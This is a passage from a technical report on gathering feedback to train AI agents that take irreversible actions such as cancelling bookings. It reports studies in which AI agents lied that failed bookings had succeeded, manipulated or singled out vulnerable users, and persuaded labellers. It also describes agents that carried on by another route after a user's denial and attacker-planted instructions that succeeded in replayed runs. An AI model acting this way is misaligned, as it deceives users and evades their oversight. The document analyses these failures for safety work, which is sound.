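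Giving more weight to labels on rare actions can help only if the old policy took those actions at least occasionally. Labels may also be missing because users complain about a cancelled trip but stay silent when the agent does well, or because an approval system blocks the most dangerous actions before they have any result to judge. BCO's correction for different situations doesn't supply these missing labels.

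In simulations, researchers usually keep labels current by letting the new policy act and then labelling what it does. Sinha and colleagues replaced their data with new trajectories after every round of training, so the labels always applied to roughly what the current policy did. For irreversible actions, a developer would have to do this in a copy of the environment, or have a labeller judge proposed actions before the agent carries them out.

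### Examples that KTO ignores

KTO's update is close to zero when an example's log-ratio is far from z₀ in either direction. This is sensible for actions the policy has already learned about, but it also happens for actions the policy has got badly wrong. The table shows how strongly a "bad" label pushes down an action's probability under KTO and under BCO's cross-entropy loss, with β = 1 and z₀ = 0.5.

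| Log-ratio of the bad action | KTO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −7 (already much less likely) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 8 (training has made it far more likely) | 0.0006 | 0.9994 |

When an action is labelled bad but the agent has learned to take it, cross-entropy pushes hardest against that action, while KTO gives it almost no weight. Giving such examples little weight can help if the label is a mistake. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with one that always gives them weight, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11 points. But learning from an occasional wrong label on a maths answer is less serious than ignoring a correct "bad" label on a deletion that the agent has learned to make.

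How often this happens depends on the length of what the labeller judged. The log-ratio of a short action can't rise very far. If the reference model cancelled A 40% of the time, training can make that at most 2.5 times as likely, a log-ratio of 0.92. The log-ratio can fall much further. If early labellers marked questions to the user "bad" because the task was unfinished, the agent could come to ask so rarely that later "good" labels would barely bring the questions back. With β = 0.1, this would take a log-ratio of about −75, which is unlikely for a single short action but possible for a long trajectory.

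Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering β and training for longer when KTO gives too little weight to examples that matter. For irreversible actions, a developer can also list every action that was labelled "bad" but that training has made more likely, and have a second person read the logs of those actions. If the label was right, the developer can give that example more weight or train on it with a cross-entropy loss.

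## Obtaining comparisons when the alternative was never carried out

Even if the booking agent never asked the user, a comparison can show that asking would have been better. This requires someone to supply the question it could have asked and some idea of what would have followed. Developers can do this in five main ways.

| Method | What the labeller compares | What the developer must assume | Main cost |
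|---|---|---|---|
| Run both actions in a copy | Two complete runs from one saved state | The copy behaves like the real system | An environment that can be restored, and extra runs |
| Judge proposals | Two actions that nobody has carried out | The labeller can predict the results | The labeller's time, and a delay if the agent waits |
| Simulate the results | Two actions with results predicted by a model | The predictions are accurate | A model that knows the field |
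| Use different tasks | Two real runs | The tasks were equally difficult | Little beyond the labelling |
| Use a fixed default | The real action and, for example, asking first | The default was possible and its value is clear | Choosing a sensible default for each kind of situation |

### Running both actions in a copy

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used copies of an environment's state to train a 30-billion-parameter model to use tools. The model carried out a task in a synthetic environment, and the researchers saved the state before up to ten of its decisions. At each saved state, they sampled two alternative decisions from the model, restored the state before each one, and let the model finish the task. A program checked whether each run met every requirement. When one decision led to success and another to failure, the two became a training pair for DPO.

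This scheme needs at most 21 complete runs per task, the original plus two for each of ten saved states. DPO trains only on the two decisions that differ, so it doesn't penalise the steps that came before them. The decisions averaged about 70 tokens each, and the shared history before them averaged about 3,300.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (simulated customer service) | 85.1 | 88.2 |
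| BFCL v4 multi-turn (function calls over several turns) | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas (tasks using many kinds of tools) | 52.8 | 56.2 |

These gains are useful for only 1,150 pairs, but uneven. The largest, 8 points, was on tasks where the request leaves out something the agent needs, much like the problem of two matching reservations. Scores fell by 1.5 points on tasks where a needed function was missing. The gain on MCP-Atlas amounts to three of 89 tasks. Yuan and colleagues didn't test DPO on pairs built in another way, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the shared starting state helped.

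*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses branches for reinforcement learning by scoring each one individually instead of forming pairs. A branch's score is its final reward minus the average reward of the other branches from the same saved state. The usual method, GRPO, starts every run from the beginning, so a run may score well because of something that happened long before the decision in question.

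Suppose half of all runs reach a situation where the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half reach one where it succeeds 10% of the time. The variance of success is 0.25 over all runs but only 0.09 among runs that start from the same situation, so branching runs from that situation removes 64% of the variance.

On benchmarks of shopping, household tasks and software repair, branching raised success rates by 4.8 to 5.9 percentage points over GRPO. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra runs, since 13 unbranched runs per task on the shopping benchmark gave 62.4% success, while branching with a similar budget gave 67.8%. Saving a state took between 0.04 and 1.9 seconds and added at most 4.2% to the run time. Slower copying would matter more. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that training can go no faster than the system can clone its environments.

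Branching where the model is least certain what to do worked better than branching at random in work by He and colleagues. For irreversible actions, this rule could miss the most important decisions if the model is confident about them. The newest models in the tests by Zhao and colleagues nearly always cancelled when the search did not show the second reservation. If an agent cancels 97% of the time, at least one of two sampled alternatives will be something other than cancelling in only about 6% of cases. A developer should therefore branch before every irreversible call and add "ask the user" as one of the branches.

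A saved state also fixes facts that the agent can't see. If the user meant reservation A, cancelling A succeeds in every branch and cancelling B fails. Training on the resulting pair teaches the agent to cancel A, though nothing it saw pointed to A. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the developer can vary which reservation the user meant while keeping everything the agent has seen the same. The developer also needs to penalize needless questions, since an agent that always asks would otherwise pass this check every time.

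Turning branches into pairs discards some information. If three decisions are tried from each saved state, and each independently has a 90% chance of success, only 27% of saved states produce both a success and a failure. At 99%, only 3% do. When all three fail, DPO has no pair to train on, but the developer could keep three "bad" labels. Because the program judges each branch separately, a copy can supply good/bad labels as well as comparisons.

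### What a copy leaves out

The method of He and colleagues assumes that a restored state behaves exactly like the original, which is reasonable for files and local databases. But *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) notes that restoring a file system can't unsend a web request, and that an agent that has rented a cloud server must send a second request to shut it down. The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit on adk.dev likewise warns that its "rewind" feature doesn't restore external systems, and that developers must do this themselves.

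Few systems offer even partial help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

A developer can replace the external systems with imitations, but the labeller then sees only what the imitations cover.

| Action | What a copy can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Making a payment | The amount and the recipient | Whether the bank blocks it or the seller agrees to a refund |
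| Sending a message | The text and the address | What the reader does next |
| Cancelling a reservation | The record marked "cancelled" | Whether another passenger takes the seat |
| Asking the user | A simulated reply | Whether the real user replies in time |

Other people's reactions are the hardest part to simulate. Researchers have tested simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that real people behaved differently from the simulated users they replaced on 165 tasks, with the same agent and scoring. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones when testing agents.

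These differences can reverse a comparison. With the earlier rewards, cancelling when the agent is 80% sure is worth −1, and asking is worth 0 if the user replies. If the simulated user always replies, asking is better, and a labeller would prefer it 73% of the time. Suppose real users reply only half the time, and an unanswered question is worth −6 because the deadline passes. Asking is then worth −3 on average, and a labeller who knew this would prefer it only 12% of the time.

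### Judging proposals before either is carried out

A labeller can also compare "cancel A" with "ask the user" before the agent does either. She can make the same comparison long after a real cancellation if the developer shows her only the part of the log before it. Since she never learns what happened, outcome bias can't affect her choice.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train on such judgements. An annotator picks the better of two actions in the same situation, and training raises the policy's probability of the chosen action relative to the other. The paper points out that a single moment can be easier to judge than a whole trajectory. Its experiments used computer-generated preferences, so they don't show how well people make these judgements.

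The labeller has to predict the consequences of both actions, and the agent can influence her prediction. Suppose the user is equally likely to want trip A or trip B cancelled. Cancelling A is then worth −4, and a labeller who understands this prefers asking the user 98% of the time. The agent adds to its proposal, "The user's messages suggest the June trip, which is reservation A." If this convinces her that A is right with 95% probability, she will value cancelling it at 0.5 and prefer that 62% of the time. Training on her choices would reward the agent for sounding convincing.

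Showing her the user's messages and the search results, without the agent's explanation, would reduce this influence. It wouldn't help with facts nobody has looked up, such as whether the flight is full. Proposals are therefore most useful when the main risk is visible beforehand, as when the search returns two reservations and the agent plans to cancel one.

### Simulating the results

Liang and colleagues tried to remove the agent's influence by simulating the result before asking for a judgement. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), uses a *world model*, which predicts what happens after an action. The world model isn't given the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its simulated results by exaggerating.

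In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Each customer bought one product or none. The world model then revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and an AI judge compared two such interactions. One language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

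In the shopping study described earlier, 200 people used one of the two trained chatbots. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable item scored −1. A suitable item scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

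This is strong evidence that simulated results can improve feedback when the important result is simple and the simulator has the data to determine it, as in this experiment, where a table listed each product's features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

The world model can be inaccurate even if the chatbot's claims are withheld from it. If it wrongly predicts that users nearly always mean the earlier trip, cancelling that trip will look safe in every comparison, and simulating more results won't correct the mistake.

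Rare disasters can distort comparisons even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose an action gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 1,000 in the other 1%. Its average value is about −9, but the action beats doing nothing in 99% of comparisons if the labeller sees one simulated result at a time. For irreversible actions, the labeller should see the range of possible results and how likely each is.

Hindsight also tends to be less informative after a cautious choice. People in the study who bought nothing learned nothing further about the products. Likewise, if an agent asks before cancelling, the log may never contain what would have happened if it had cancelled without asking, so the developer would have to simulate the cancellation too.

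### Comparing runs from different tasks

Comparing two real runs from different tasks avoids both copies and predictions. The labeller sees what happened in each run, say Monday's and Tuesday's, and picks the better one. But her choice depends on the tasks as well as on what the agent did.

Suppose Monday's user has a flexible ticket and many good options, while Tuesday's user has a ticket from a bankrupt airline and will lose money whatever happens.

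| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best available action | 8 | −2 |
| Value of what the agent did | 5 | −2 |
| Value lost through the agent's choice | 3 | 0 |

A labeller who compares results will prefer Monday's run 99.9% of the time, although the agent made a mistake on Monday and none on Tuesday. If she instead compares how well the agent chose, as in the regret model, she will prefer Tuesday's run 95% of the time. But this requires her to know what else the agent could have done in each task, which is the same information the developer was missing.

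If each task has only one recorded action, more comparisons won't distinguish a hard task from a bad choice, because every new task adds its own unknown difficulty. A reward model can distinguish them only if the agent acted differently in similar tasks.

These comparisons link values across situations. Labellers can show which kind of harm is worse by comparing a missed wedding with a lost $50 fee, and comparisons within either task can't show this. The cross-task comparisons still don't supply a zero point, because adding the same amount to every value in the table would change no preference.

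Matching similar situations reduces the confounding. *STAPO* (2026) describes grouping actions from separate runs that passed through the same state, or a similar one when the observations are free text. When their agent has numerical rewards, Khorasani and colleagues compare its current action with the action recorded in the most similar stored situation, using the agent's own estimates of the two actions' values. Their method did at least as well as a standard reward-based algorithm on six simulated control tasks.

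Similar records can differ in an important way. Two flight cancellations may match in destination, price and wording, but one flight has seats left for rebooking and the other is full. A developer should match records first on facts that affect whether the action can be undone, then on general similarity.

### Comparing with a fixed default

The developer can use the same alternative for every action instead of finding a new one each time. For example, the labeller might always answer "Was this better than asking the user first?" An ordinary good/bad label compares the action with an imaginary alternative at the labeller's threshold. A fixed default replaces that alternative with a specific action, so the developer knows what the threshold is and can read "better than asking" as "good" and "worse than asking" as "bad".

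The chatbot experiment shows why this is useful. Comparing the two chatbots shows only that one scored 0.59 higher than the other. But buying nothing scored 0 and the chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored −0.16, so customers who used it would have done better, on average, to buy nothing.

The labeller still has to imagine what the default would have led to. This should get easier with practice, since the default is always the same, and the developer can show her some real cases in which the agent asked. Her threshold can drift if her opinion of the default changes, for example because she starts to find the agent's questions annoying.

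Doing nothing is a poor default when it also causes harm. Suppose the user asked the agent to cancel one of two trips and will lose the full fare unless the agent acts within ten minutes. The user rarely answers that quickly. The table gives an assumed value for each option, where 0 means the user loses nothing.

| Action | Value | Preferred to doing nothing | Preferred to asking |
|---|---|---|---|
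| Cancel A | −4 | 98% | 88% |
| Ask the user | −6 | 88% | – |
| Cancel both trips | −7 | 73% | 27% |
| Do nothing | −8 | – | 12% |

With a threshold at 0, cancelling A would be labelled "bad" 98% of the time, although it is the best option. A comparison between cancelling A and doing nothing correctly favours cancelling A. But when doing nothing is terrible, many bad actions also beat it. Cancelling both trips is one of them, so an agent trained to take any action that beats doing nothing could learn to cancel both.

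Comparing each action with both defaults, doing nothing and asking, works better here because only cancelling A beats both. These comparisons still wouldn't rule out an action that was slightly better than both defaults but much worse than another option. If the agent has several ways to act, the developer also needs to compare those with each other.

The effect of doing nothing can also change partway through a task. If the agent stops before cancelling the old flight, the user still has a ticket, but if it stops between cancelling that flight and booking the new one, the user has none. The default at that point might be to finish the new booking or call a human agent, so the developer should give the labeller a default for each stage.

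### Markov decision contests

Some preferences can't be expressed by any reward function. The earlier paper by Colaço Carr and colleagues gives the example of "unacceptable risk", in which somebody ranks every plan with no chance of a particular disaster above every plan with some chance of it. Expected reward can't represent this ranking because a large enough gain would always outweigh a small enough risk, but an optimal policy can still exist.

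Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study how an agent could learn from comparisons without first turning them into rewards. They define a *Markov decision contest*, in which a function M gives the strength of preference between any two moments, each consisting of a situation and an action. Swapping the two moments reverses the sign of M. The preferences may form cycles.

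To compare two policies, the model picks a random moment from the long-run behaviour of each and calculates the average preference between them. A policy is optimal if it never loses this contest on average, whichever policy it faces. The paper proves three results, provided that every policy eventually settles into a single pattern of behaviour:

- An optimal policy needs only the current situation and no memory of earlier ones, though it may have to choose at random.
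- A computer can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions. With 100 situations and three actions, the calculation has 401 variables, although there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ policies that always take the same action in each situation.
- An algorithm called Hedged Policy Iteration approaches an optimal policy. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed limit on its error. This result also requires that behaviour doesn't get locked into a fixed rhythm.

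In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and compares each moment with the others from the same batch. Moments better than the batch average get a positive score, and the algorithm makes the actions that tend to lead to them more likely. Scores are therefore relative to the policy's own average, which moves as the policy changes, much like the baseline in COACH, so a positive score doesn't show that an action was worth taking.

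Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks with up to 2,048 steps. In 12 of them, the confidence interval for its learning efficiency was above or overlapped that of an earlier preference-based method, though an overlap doesn't show a clear advantage on that task. In 11 tasks, a program calculated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from people.

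The algorithm needs far more access to a real booking system than a developer has. It collects new runs from the current policy in every round and needs a preference between any two moments it samples. A batch of 1,000 moments contains 499,500 pairs, so in practice a program or a trained preference model has to supply the preferences.

Irreversible actions also conflict with the assumption that each policy settles into a single long-run pattern. If losing trip A and losing trip B are both permanent, the agent's long-run situation depends on which it lost. The assumption can hold if every run ends and a new task begins, but then the preferences have to reflect the full harm before the reset. Otherwise, the harm from a cancelled trip goes uncounted once the next task starts.

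If the three preferences in the earlier cycle of asking, cancelling A and cancelling B are equally strong, the mathematically optimal policy chooses each action a third of the time. Two-thirds of users would then have a trip cancelled without being asked. Before training on such a cycle, a developer should find out whether it comes from labelling errors or from disagreement between labellers.

### Repairing a reward function with fewer comparisons

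A developer who already has a rough reward function may need far fewer comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose *preference-based reward repair*, which keeps the developer's reward function and learns a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

For the booking agent, the original reward might give one point for every completed cancellation, so the agent would learn to cancel without asking. The labeller compares the agent's runs with those of a fixed *reference policy*, such as one that always asks, and the method learns to lower the reward for cancelling when two reservations match. The agent trains on the repaired reward, and the process repeats. This resembles comparing each action with a default, except that the default is a whole policy.

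The method limits changes to the original reward. When the original reward already ranks two runs correctly, the method penalises any correction to either. When the original reward ranks them wrongly, the method penalises corrections to the preferred run, which favours lowering the other run's score. These penalties also discourage adding the same amount to every reward, so the developer's original zero point tends to stay the same. That zero point may still be wrong, and it can shift more easily as the penalties fade over later rounds.

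Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and tomato watering. After two rounds of corrections, their method did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best on traffic control, and by the end it still matched or beat them on all four. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked. On insulin dosing, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse.

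The final policy is provably at least as good as the reference policy, but only with unlimited data and error-free preferences based on regret. The experiments used simulated preferences, and each was repeated only three times. The method reduces the number of comparisons, but the agent must still make its mistakes before anyone can correct them. If its actions are irreversible, it has to make those mistakes in a copy of the environment.

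## Combining the two formats in a feedback pipeline for agents

A developer can train a booking agent in a copy of the environment, but the deployed agent cancels real reservations. People and programs can judge each action at several stages, some before the agent acts. The table shows how one cancellation moves through a possible pipeline.

| Stage | Feedback available | Who gives it | What it is for |
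|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A probability that each draft is bad, and comparisons between drafts | An AI judge or reward model | Ruling out risky drafts, then choosing among the rest |
| Permission | Approve or deny, which is an absolute label | The user or an automated check | Deciding whether this action goes ahead |
| Execution | None, but the log saves the evidence | – | Later review |
| Report to the user | Thumbs up or down, complaints | The user | Finding problems |
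| Later review | Good/bad labels, and comparisons with a constructed alternative | A trained labeller or an AI judge | Measuring how often the agent does harm, and supplying training data |
| Training | Both formats | The developer combines them | Updating the agent and its probability estimates |

### Proposal: the decision rule

Suppose the user's messages point to reservation A, and the agent drafts several ways to carry out the request. Let q be the probability that a draft leads to a bad result. If a good result gains G, a bad one loses L and asking the user is worth 0, the agent should act only if

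(1 − q)·G > q·L

The probability of a good result times its gain, G, must exceed the probability of a bad result, q, times its loss, L. This means q must be below G/(G + L). With the earlier rewards, where a right cancellation gains 1 and a wrong one loses 9, the limit is 10%.

| Draft | Estimated q | Expected value | Expected value if the real q is four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel A with the airline | 4% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
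| Cancel A through the website that sold it | 5% | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Cancel A and the hotel booked with it | 20% | −1.0 | −7.0 |

The drafts have the same order in both value columns, so a model trained only on comparisons would rank them correctly either way. But the agent can cancel A if the estimates are right, and should ask the user if they are four times too low. The rule therefore needs *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the actions with an estimated q of 5% turn out badly. A developer can check this only with absolute labels.

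Comparisons become useful once the rule has removed the unacceptable drafts. The estimates for the airline draft and the website draft are too close to rank one above the other, and both would probably be labelled "good". A labeller who compares them might notice that the airline confirms a cancellation at once while the website takes a day. The pipeline should apply the rule first, because otherwise the draft that also cancels the hotel might win a comparison on convenience.

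The code editor Cursor uses a rule like this for its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version in which the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. The model should therefore show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance and rejection are absolute labels, and showing nothing is the zero point. Cursor can learn from mistakes with little harm because a bad suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment.

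### What the agent has to look up first

No estimate of q can account for a reservation that the agent hasn't seen. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if each claim behind the request is settled by what the agent has seen or by the user's answer, or is disclosed to the user while the action can still be undone. Disclosure can't justify an irreversible action, so a labeller judging a cancellation can check whether the agent had seen that only one reservation matched or the user had said which one to cancel. She can do this without knowing how the cancellation turned out.

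Opening the second matching record seems to make agents much less likely to take the irreversible action. When the search showed one record but gave a total of two, the older agents rarely went ahead after opening the other record, but they took the irreversible action in about three quarters of the runs where they left it unopened. The agents chose whether to open it, so this alone doesn't show that opening it made them stop. gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs at low reasoning effort and 95% at high effort, and its share of irreversible actions fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time when only one record matched. A developer could therefore add a separate good/bad label for whether the agent opened the other record.

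Some failures need a better search tool instead of more feedback. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. This holds for every policy, including one trained on perfect labels. They also tested different tools in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode. Thirteen older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the tool returned the wrong customer first. They never did so when the tool returned no account until the user supplied a matching street address, and they completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode. The simulated user always knew the address and told the truth, so results with real users would probably be worse.

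### How many labels the rule needs

Suppose a labeller reviews 300 randomly chosen cancellations and finds none bad. If 1% of all cancellations were bad, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels with no bad case, because 0.999^3,000 is also about 5%.

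The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the cost of a mistake.

| Loss from a bad result, if a good one gains 1 | Highest acceptable q | Labels needed if none is bad | Labels needed if one is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 999 | 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

These figures assume that the cases are independent and that the labeller catches every bad one. If seeded bad cases show that she misses a quarter of them, 300 clean labels only show that the rate is below about 1.3%, and the developer needs 400 clean labels to lower that bound to 1%.

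The limit also applies to the average cancellation, while the decision rule depends on the risk of a particular one. If only 2% of 3,000 labelled cancellations involved two matching reservations, the developer has 60 labels for the ambiguous kind, and the bad rate there could be nearly 5%. Sampling ambiguous cancellations separately would be better. Sampling from all tool calls would be wasteful, because at the 0.8% rate Anthropic measured, the developer would have to go through about 375,000 calls to find 3,000 irreversible ones.

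Comparisons can't replace these labels, because even 3,000 wins over an alternative wouldn't show that any of the actions was good.

### Permission: which actions to ask about

Calibrated estimates take a long time to collect, so a developer also needs a rule that works from the first day. Waghmare and Sufi base their rule on whether the action can be undone, and they set a default for each of their five classes.

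| Class | What can be recovered | Default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state, from a saved copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable state, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or use a budget the user approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Something, but only through another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
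| R4, irreversible | Nothing | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An unfamiliar tool counts as R4 unless trusted information about it suggests a lower class. Once the agent has read any data, a *session guard* also raises to R4 every call that could send data to an outsider, unless the developer has approved the destination.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where different policies would have asked for permission. An attacker's planted instructions had succeeded in 47 of the runs, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those.

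| Policy | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions it would have asked about, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 1,895 | 18 |
| Reversibility classes with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but treating web pages as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The session guard covered 11 more harmful actions than the simple read/write rule and made nine more requests in harmless runs, a rise of 0.47%. All 11 came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Without that choice, the classes did no better than the read/write rule. The classes didn't reduce interruptions, although the researchers had hoped they would. With either policy, the user would have received about 1.6 requests per harmless run.

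Nobody answered the requests in this replay, so it can't show how many of the 29 actions a user would have stopped.

### What an approval is worth as a label

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

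Anthropic was testing its own product, and people working on a project that isn't theirs may be less careful than usual. Still, 13.6% is very low. At that rate, users in the replay above would have stopped about four of the 29 harmful actions.

An approval is a poor "good" label. Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous action, and users deny 13.6% of dangerous actions and 3% of safe ones. An approval lowers the probability that the action is dangerous only from 1% to 0.9%. A denial is more informative, raising the probability to 4.4%, but most denied actions are still safe. If the developer counted 300 approvals as 300 "good" labels, the rate of dangerous actions would seem to be below 1%. Because users miss 86% of dangerous actions, the same approvals only support an upper limit of about 7%.

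Habit has also led many users to stop answering approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that the user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files. If a log records all these actions as "approved", those labels don't reflect a user's judgement of the actions.

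Letting users set an agent's permissions in advance doesn't necessarily prevent overreach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked about. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. People who decided on every action individually blocked 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions.

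The information shown in the prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one, a user wants an auditor to receive only invoice totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor "report.csv", which it has filled with raw invoice rows. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

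| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it gave a further adjusted gain of 7.9 points, but that could be due to chance, since the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers knew to look for problems, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had little chance to fall into the habit of approving. A developer who wants to learn from permission decisions should save the exact prompt with each decision, because the same person could approve an action with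 one prompt and deny it with another.

Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the system asked about roughly 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about all of them, 57% did. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire like this, so it can't show how many requests a real one can handle. But it shows a gap in the decision rule, which treats the burden of asking as fixed even though each unnecessary question can make later answers less reliable.

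People seem to pay attention when a decision is less routine. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, although many of them may just want a different approach. For a booking agent, this suggests letting an automated check handle the routine calls and asking the user only about the few actions that can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

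A denial needs careful handling too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests and watched the agent carry on by another route. If the user refuses to let the agent cancel A through the airline, the agent shouldn't try the website. The developer should find out whether the user objected to the method or to the cancellation, and apply the "bad" label to whichever it was.

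### Execution: what to save

The time while the action runs is the last chance to save what a labeller will need, though nobody judges the action at this stage. The log should contain what the agent had seen, the drafts it rejected, its estimate of q, the permission prompt and the agent's version. Where possible, the agent should also save the state from before the action. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action counts as restorable only if the system confirms the saved copy before the action starts.

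A saved copy doesn't guarantee a safe recovery, as their tests on small local examples show.

- Restoring a whole file brought back the original, but it erased a later edit in all eight tests where somebody had changed the file since. Merging the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the merging tool left the file for a person to sort out.
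- The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, normally worked. If the user was in the middle of a merge, it restored the files but lost the record of the merge.
- Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a box with formatting, the text was gone in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi's cases show that "can be undone" is an absolute label that may be wrong in some situations, so a developer should test it before letting the agent act without permission. The cases were chosen to test particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

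### The report to the user

The user's next judgement depends on what the agent reports. Zhao and colleagues found that one older agent, Qwen3.5-27B, went ahead in about half of its runs when the search listed a total of two matches but showed only one record. In 63% of the runs where it acted, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after it had taken the irreversible action.

This disclosure is too late to prevent the harm, but it affects the label. Suppose two agents each cancel one of two equally likely reservations in each of 100 runs, and each is wrong 50 times. One agent mentions the second reservation, so its users check and give 50 "bad" labels. The other only reports "Done", and just ten of the 50 affected users notice the mistake before rating it, so it gets 90% "good" labels despite making as many mistakes. With equal weights on good and bad labels, KTO would reinforce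 the silent agent's runs and have no net effect on the honest agent's, so training on these ratings would teach agents not to mention the second reservation.

When Zhao and colleagues told 13 older agents that the action was reversible, those that had held back acted more often, but the agents didn't become more open about acting. Of the 12 that acted when the search only counted the second record, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

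*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an even worse result from repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When an AI judge removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination.

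In another task, users wanted support for harmful habits, but only 2% rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else, so average scores would hardly have revealed the problem. The main experiments used a small 2024 model, though larger models of the time also learned harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the feedback rather than to KTO. Comparisons from the same users would probably have had the same fault, because a user who can't see that a booking failed will prefer "Your flight is booked" to "The booking failed".

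### Later review

A labeller with the saved log can judge the agent's decision and its report separately, so the agent is no longer rewarded for leaving information out of the report. The table shows how she might answer for an agent that saw there were two reservations, cancelled reservation A, and then mentioned the second one.

| Question | Format | Answer |
|---|---|---|
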